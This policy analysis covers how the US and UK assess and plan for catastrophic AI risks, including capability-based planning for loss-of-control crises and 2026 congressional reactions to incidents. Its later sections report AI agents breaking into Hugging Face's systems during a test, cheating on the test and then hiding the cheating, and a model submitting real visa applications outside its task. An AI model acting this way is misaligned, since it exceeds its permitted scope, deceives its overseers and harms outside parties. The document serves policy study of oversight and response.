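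A test of response capabilities suits new technologies well because assessors can check whether the government could isolate a data centre even if they can't estimate when an AI system will escape. Mengesha and colleagues call the assessment the only way Britain currently has to prepare for sudden AI emergencies, and they want to build on it with planning designed for AI.

For now, the assessment of response capabilities probably covers little of the risk from AI. The assessors compare those capabilities with the government's worst-case scenarios, and the government classes AI as a chronic risk. If none of the scenarios is an AI emergency, the assessors could find the country ready for a cyberattack by human hackers without checking whether anyone can shut down a runaway AI model.

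### Compared with the American system

Britain's main advantage over the United States is that someone is responsible for each risk in its register. DHS had no office that assessed all homeland security risks when the OECD examined it, and the planned American register was still unfinished in June 2026. Britain also passes its results to the local level. In England, 38 partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers write registers for their own areas. Most state and local planners in the United States could not use the classified 2011 assessment.

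The American system has a broader scope than the British one. Congress wants estimates that cover the next 30 years and include human extinction, while the British register covers harm to the United Kingdom and its interests over no more than five years. Readers of HSOAC's study can also check the evidence on AI source by source and see how confident the researchers were. The British register's scores come from a classified assessment, so outsiders can see where a risk sits on the grid but not all the evidence for its position.

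American failures are also easier to see. GAO published how the 17 assessments of AI in infrastructure did on each of its checks. The Cabinet Office mentions "systemic findings" from its 2026 review of 23 response capabilities, but does not describe them or say how many of the capabilities were good enough.

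## How findings reach plans, exercises and budgets

An assessment of catastrophic risk reduces the danger only if somebody acts on it, for instance by changing a plan, rehearsing a response or spending money differently. The 2022 Act requires DHS and FEMA to write a plan and test it in an exercise, and leaves spending to the normal budget process.

### The annex and the exercise

Section 824 of the U.S. Code tells DHS to add an annex to each Federal Interagency Operational Plan. These plans set out how federal agencies work together on disasters. The annex must contain a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophic incident, the smallest of the Act's three scales of disaster. The strategy has four aims:

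- to meet people's basic needs;
- to coordinate the response with state, local and tribal governments, companies and relief organisations;
- to encourage people and communities to prepare, so that they do not have to rely on government relief;
- to arrange for allied countries to provide goods and services.

It must also describe how the government would alert the public when a threat is rising, how it would increase the supply of essential goods, and which legal powers it would use.

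Congress told the planners to assume that several levels of critical infrastructure have failed, possibly including transport, communications, energy, health care and water. They must also assume that state and local governments are in equally bad shape or can barely function, and that the armed forces cannot do much to help, either because they are fighting a war or because of the catastrophe itself.

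American disaster response is normally "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported", a principle quoted by the OECD. Hurricane planners can usually count on a working governor's office and on troops with helicopters. The annex has to allow for having neither, which helps explain why it relies so heavily on households and allies. The strategy also has to explain how to coordinate with state governments that may have stopped working.

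Because the assumptions don't specify a cause, the annex could be useful in a disaster caused by a new technology. But a plan for food, water and medicine would not cover how to find a runaway AI system and shut it down.

The Act's biggest weakness is that it barely connects the annex to the risk assessment. DHS must involve the same federal partners in both, but section 824 doesn't require the annex to use the assessment's findings, so DHS could meet its duty without consulting the 2024 study.

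The Act also sets no deadline for the annex, and the later deadlines depend on when it is completed. FEMA must lead an exercise within a year of the annex's completion, as part of a national programme that must hold national exercises at least every two years, according to the legal text on GovInfo. DHS must then send Congress an after-action report within a year of the exercise. If DHS added the annex on 1 January 2027 and used all the time allowed, the report would reach Congress on 1 January 2029, six years after the Act passed.

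It is unclear whether DHS has added the annex or FEMA has held the exercise. The Act gives the Secretary of Homeland Security no new authority beyond coordinating the assessments and reports. If planners found that nobody had the power to disconnect a dangerous data centre, for example, DHS could only recommend that Congress create that power.

### Why findings get stuck

The OECD divided the management of new risks into seven stages and rated how well DHS handled each one. It gave six stages the same rating.

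| Stage | Rating | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Identify new risks | Progressing | New programmes exist, but senior leaders still raise most risks |
| Assess them and share information | Progressing | Agencies use different methods and have no common process |
| Judge readiness and find gaps | Progressing to established | Agencies do this well for known risks but poorly for unforeseen ones |
| Develop and rank recommendations | Progressing | The work depends on leaders' attention |
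| Hold exercises | Progressing | The exercise system is fairly mature, but exercises on new risks are not |
| Write flexible plans | Progressing | DHS has started but has not made this routine |
| Carry out recommendations | Progressing | No direct process leads from a finding to a budget, strategy or policy |

The ratings are too similar to show where the process fails, but a DHS official told the OECD that no office assesses risk across the whole of homeland security. Without one, the official said, nobody can show leaders objectively that one danger has grown and another has shrunk, so leaders take up whatever has caught their attention.

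Even then, somebody has to accept responsibility, and leaders have little reason to volunteer. The official said that they may not want extra duties without extra resources, since "failure could result in blame". Suppose an analyst finds that dozens of water utilities depend on the same AI product. An agency head who takes on the problem has to pay for the work out of an existing budget and could be blamed if it fails, while few people will notice if it succeeds.

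The official also gave an example of a finding that did lead to action. After criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, DHS interviewed senior officials about what had gone wrong and made recommendations. These became a high priority only when Russia invaded Ukraine, and DHS then carried them out. During the war, DHS also formed a group that brought together CISA's cyber specialists and FEMA's specialists in physical damage. The official said this was the first time they had worked together in this way.

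DHS did not act on the recommendations until a second crisis, but because it had already written them, it could move quickly once leaders became interested. An assessment that nobody uses this year may still be worth having if it includes practical measures that officials could adopt in a hurry.

The OECD relied on official documents and two interviews, one with the DHS official and one with someone at FEMA who covered science and technology. Most of the criticism comes from the DHS official, who spoke in September 2024. GAO's audit of the AI assessments and Andrew Janca's account of the national risk assessments both support that criticism, which reduces the risk that one frustrated employee has given a misleading picture.

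The national exercise programme produces reports after its exercises, but the official said that DHS has no government-wide process for reviewing real disasters and giving recommendations to everyone involved. If a disaster shows that FEMA needs data from another department, each may review its own performance without anybody fixing how they share data.

### Three kinds of plan

Planners have to decide how much to assume about the cause of a disaster. The three kinds of plan that the DHS official described differ in how much detail they can give:

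- A **scenario-specific plan**, for instance for an anthrax attack on a city, can name the drug, the number of doses and the people who will hand them out.
- A **condition-based plan**, for instance for a long power cut, can specify where generators should go and which hospitals get fuel first.
- A **scenario-agnostic plan**, for any major incident, can say only who is in charge, how agencies share information and how they make decisions.

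More specific plans are more useful for the events they fit, but they fit fewer events. DHS therefore writes a general base plan and tests it against specific scenarios. Because the scenarios are used as tests, they do not have to be good forecasts. For example, if a base plan says that agencies will "consult technical experts", an exercise about an escaped AI model would show whether anyone had those experts' contact details.

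General plans can be too vague to guide a response. They also tend to include the people who responded to past disasters. The official said that new risks force planners to think beyond traditional roles, and that DHS was working on plans to include more organisations in FEMA's national coordination centre. In an AI emergency, these would presumably have to include AI developers and cloud computing companies, which have no role in a typical flood response.

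### Planning by capability

Planners can also start from what a government must be able to do. In *capability-based planning*, they work out which tasks a varied set of scenarios would require, group the tasks into response capabilities, and compare these with what agencies can already do to identify what still needs to be built.

DHS derived its 2007 Target Capabilities List from the 15 National Planning Scenarios. The current National Preparedness Goal, from 2015, lists 32 "core capabilities" for prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery. FEMA reports on them every year, so a capability on the list gets regular attention that a finding in a research report may never receive.

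The results depend on the scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues argue that the large share of attacks among the original 15 scenarios skewed the list towards terrorism, and that scenarios from the mid-2000s kept shaping it long after the threats had changed.

Their own proposal applies the method to AI crises and is meant to avoid both faults. It covers four classes of crisis and describes each with three yes-or-no questions.

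| Class | Questions used to vary the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is access to the AI concentrated in a few hands? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is that person or group authorised to use the AI in this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the use authorised? Is access concentrated? |
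| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers for each of the four classes, or 32 possible scenarios. The library has slightly fewer (Mengesha and colleagues give both 28 and 29). When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the most severe one.

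The questions make the team include cases it might have overlooked. The biology class, for example, must include accidents in authorised laboratories, which the National Planning Scenarios left out. But the choice of questions is a judgement, and none of them covers whether a crisis takes hours or years, which greatly affects what a government can do.

### Rating what a government would need

Mengesha and colleagues define a capability as an action combined with a target. "Contain" and "deployment", for example, make up the ability to cut off an AI model that is already in use. They list 65 capabilities that a government might need, and rate each one against each scenario as follows:

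1. Write down what using the capability would mean in this scenario, and check whether the scenario creates a need for it. If not, stop.
2. Find the earliest moment at which a well-meaning government would know that it should act and would be able to reach the target.
3. Score effectiveness from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (it changes the course of the crisis).
4. Decide whether the response would fail without this capability.
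5. Score side effects from 1 (only money and effort) to 3 (harm that lasts for years, or that falls on people who were in little danger).
6. Decide whether a competent government could improvise the capability in time.

Raters give their reasons before their scores, so others can see whether a disagreement is about the crisis or only about what a score of "2" means.

The ratings do not say what to buy. For that, a government needs a *decision rule*, a set of conditions that reflects what it cares about. Under each rule, a capability's result is the share of scenarios in which it meets the conditions. The pilot used five rules:

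- **No-regret:** the capability is needed, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and has side effects of no more than 2.
- **Decisive-only:** it scores 3 for effectiveness and has side effects of no more than 2.
- **Do-no-harm:** it scores at least 2 for effectiveness and has side effects of 1.
- **Load-bearing:** it scores at least 2 for effectiveness and has no substitute.
- **Worst-case:** it scores at least 2 for effectiveness, has no substitute, and the scenario threatens human extinction.

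Institutional mobilisation, which means getting the right agencies working on the crisis, might score 2 for effectiveness and 1 for side effects in one scenario. It would pass the no-regret rule because it helps and does little damage, but fail the decisive-only rule because better-organised agencies would not change the course of this crisis by themselves.

Across the whole library, too, institutional mobilisation and joint action with other countries were the two leading capabilities under nearly every rule. But under the decisive-only rule, institutional mobilisation scored 0.04, which would be one scenario in 28. Cutting off a model already in use scored highest under that rule, at 0.32, which would be nine scenarios in 28. Good coordination helps in most crises but rarely ends one, so a government that could afford only one capability would have to choose between helping in most crises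 and being able to end some of them.

### What the pilot can support

Mengesha and colleagues collected ratings for only 13 of the 65 capabilities, at most two for each, and supplied most of the ratings themselves. They say the ranking is tentative. A full study would need thousands of judgements from outside experts.

Most of the rules gave similar rankings. If a larger study confirmed this, officials who disagree about how much risk to accept could still agree on what to build first. However, some of the agreement comes from how the team wrote the rules. Under four of the five, an effectiveness score of 2 is enough, so a capability that often scores 2 has a good chance of doing well under all four. The fifth requires a 3, and it is the only one that changed the order.

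The ratings also suggest that governments could improvise much less in a loss-of-control crisis than in a cyberattack. In loss-of-control scenarios, 62 per cent of the cases the team rated involved a capability that a government would need but could not put together in time. For cyberattacks the figure was 36 per cent, presumably because governments already have people and procedures for dealing with hackers.

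Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13 capabilities, with no substitutes. If each of the 12 had an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the response would have only a 28 per cent chance of working. Making one capability fully reliable would raise that to 31 per cent, so a government that improved one a year might see little benefit for a long time. This conclusion assumes that all 12 are indispensable, which two raters could easily misjudge for a crisis that has never happened.

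The method does not estimate what each capability would cost, and Mengesha and colleagues say that it ranks capabilities without showing how to divide resources among them. They recommend two measures that should cost very little. A government could choose a lead agency for each class of AI crisis now, and check whether it has working contacts with AI developers, suppliers and foreign regulators. Choosing lead agencies would also address the problem the DHS official described, because nobody would have to volunteer.

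### The likeliest case or many futures

This method reflects a disagreement about whether to plan for the most likely disaster or for many possible ones. Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. A specialised programme would prevent 80 per cent of the damage from the most likely AI crisis and none of the damage from any other. A general programme would prevent 30 per cent of the damage from every crisis. If all the crises would be equally harmful, the specialised programme would prevent more damage on average only when the most likely crisis has more than a 37.5 per cent chance of being the one that happens.

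The best argument for planning around the most likely case is that probabilities matter even when planners leave them out. Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario the same weight, and admit that the weight of each type of scenario then depends on how many of them are in the library. Suppose a capability helps in 7 of 28 scenarios and so scores 0.25. If the team adds seven more scenarios like those seven, the score rises to 0.4, although the real risks are the same. Explicit probabilities would at least let critics see the assumption. For a hazard with good records, such as flooding on a well-measured river, ignoring those probabilities would waste money.

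The case for planning for many scenarios is that even the most likely one may be improbable. If there are 20 plausible AI crises and the most likely has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the programme specialised for it prevents only 8 per cent of the expected damage. Experts may also disagree about which crisis is most likely, and planners who prepare for the right kind of disaster can still get the details wrong, as Britain did when it prepared for pandemic influenza and faced COVID-19.

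In July 2026 Jackson added an economic argument for resilience, addressed to people who want the United States to win the AI race. He expects accidents to become a normal part of using AI, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already complicated and tightly connected. He argues that countries that limit the damage will keep more of the benefits.

A government that cared only about competition might still pay for backup systems and faster recovery, as an invented example shows. Suppose one country gains $500 billion a year from advanced AI but loses $200 billion of it to accidents and misuse. A rival starts two years later and makes the same gains but loses only $100 billion a year. The rival catches up eight years after the leader started, when each has netted $2.4 trillion, and then pulls ahead.

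Jackson's argument applies best to the middle range of futures he studies, between extraordinary abundance and human extinction. Measures that help a country absorb hundreds of costly accidents might do little if people lost control of AI altogether. Mengesha and colleagues found that the capabilities needed only in their existential scenarios were all forms of containment, such as cutting off computing power or isolating models. A government could therefore spend most of its money on general resilience and add these few containment measures for the existential scenarios.

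For AI, the case for planning across many futures is currently stronger, because there is no evidence that one crisis is much more likely than the rest. If incident reports began to show the same failure repeatedly, a specialised programme against it would make more sense.

### What prompted action in Washington

The National Risk Register that President Trump ordered in March 2025 could provide the link between assessments and budgets that the OECD found missing. But it was still unfinished in June 2026, so it can hardly have influenced earlier budgets.

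The changes to FEMA's role could also delay the exercise that the 2022 Act requires. The administrator's memorandum on "emergency management" cannot repeal a statute, but the exercise has no fixed date, and an agency unsure of its mission could easily put it off.

Most new AI proposals in 2026 followed incidents. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. On 23 July, while the White House was monitoring the incident, lawmakers proposed an AI Kill Switch Act that would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Six House members from both parties also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. These bills may already have been in preparation before the incident. If so,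 the incident would explain their timing better than their content.

Lawmakers made further proposals after more incidents. Semafor reported growing support for a bipartisan safety bill in the Senate, and Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. Representative Ro Khanna wanted the government to certify new models.

#### Two reports for an anniversary

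Two House committees published reviews for the 25th anniversary of the 11 September 2001 attacks. The Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) looked back at reforms to the intelligence agencies. The Homeland Security Committee's 103-page report gave more attention to AI. It warned that AI had made complex attacks easier for unsophisticated attackers, according to *Garbarino report warns of AI-driven national security risks* (Billy House, Newsday, 2026).

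The passages Newsday quoted describe ways AI could help an attacker, but not how likely a catastrophe is or which defence to fund first. The committee might have found some of this in the catastrophic risk report that DHS owes Congress, but the 2022 Act does not require DHS to send the report to that committee. The two House committees that must receive it are Armed Services, and Transportation and Infrastructure.

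The proposed budget also seems to be at odds with the warning. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, said the administration's plan for fiscal year 2027 would cut another 900 positions from CISA. Three months earlier, the agency had been preparing to hire hundreds of people.

#### The Senate hearing

On 30 September a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Josh Hawley, had already sent OpenAI 16 questions about the July incident, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

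OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Chris Painter, the president of METR, which evaluates AI models, told the senators that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide the cheating.

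Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system guided the attacker towards the utility's control network and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Other utilities could copy this defence without waiting for an estimate of the yearly chance of an attack.

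The Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) lists researchers, a law professor and Gaudette as the hearing's five witnesses. None came from DHS or any other part of the government, although the hearing's title mentioned "securing the homeland". The senators heard a detailed account of one incident and several expert warnings, but no official explained how the government ranks this danger against others or what it would do in a crisis. The full committee could have asked for this information, since it is one of the four committees that should receive the catastrophic risk report.

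#### Calls for mandatory assessments

Hawley also announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Democrats at the hearing focused on mandatory safety standards and reviews. The day before, AI executives had signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding". Senator Andy Kim said voluntary commitments would not be enough. Several Republicans were more worried about falling behind China.

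Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wanted Congress to require evaluations of models during development and internal use. The audits proposed in the House in July would also be compulsory. Such checks could show whether a model is secure or has dangerous abilities, but not how many people want to misuse it or whether a city could cope with the result.

A bill by Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal would go further by requiring the Department of Energy to test advanced AI and evaluate the risk of "adverse AI incidents", including loss of control. This is much closer to a national risk assessment. It also overlaps with DHS's existing duty under the 2022 Act. No single office does this job now, and the bill would give part of it to a second department.

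None of these proposals appears to rest on the 2024 catastrophic risk assessment, partly because it included no probability for an AI catastrophe and no plans for responding to one. Lawmakers also find it easier to act on an incident than on an assessment, because an incident has a date, a victim and a company to question. But laws that follow incidents tend to address the last one, and an engineered pandemic would do terrible harm before lawmakers learned which laws were missing.

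#### Reporting incidents

In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. The government processed none of the applications, but it responded quickly. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

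Regular reports could eventually supply some of the evidence that risk assessors have lacked, such as how often agents leave their test environments and how quickly people notice. Kim worried at the hearing that many incidents never become public. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. If the department doesn't share the reports, DHS and the agencies responsible for power and water will still have to assess AI without them.
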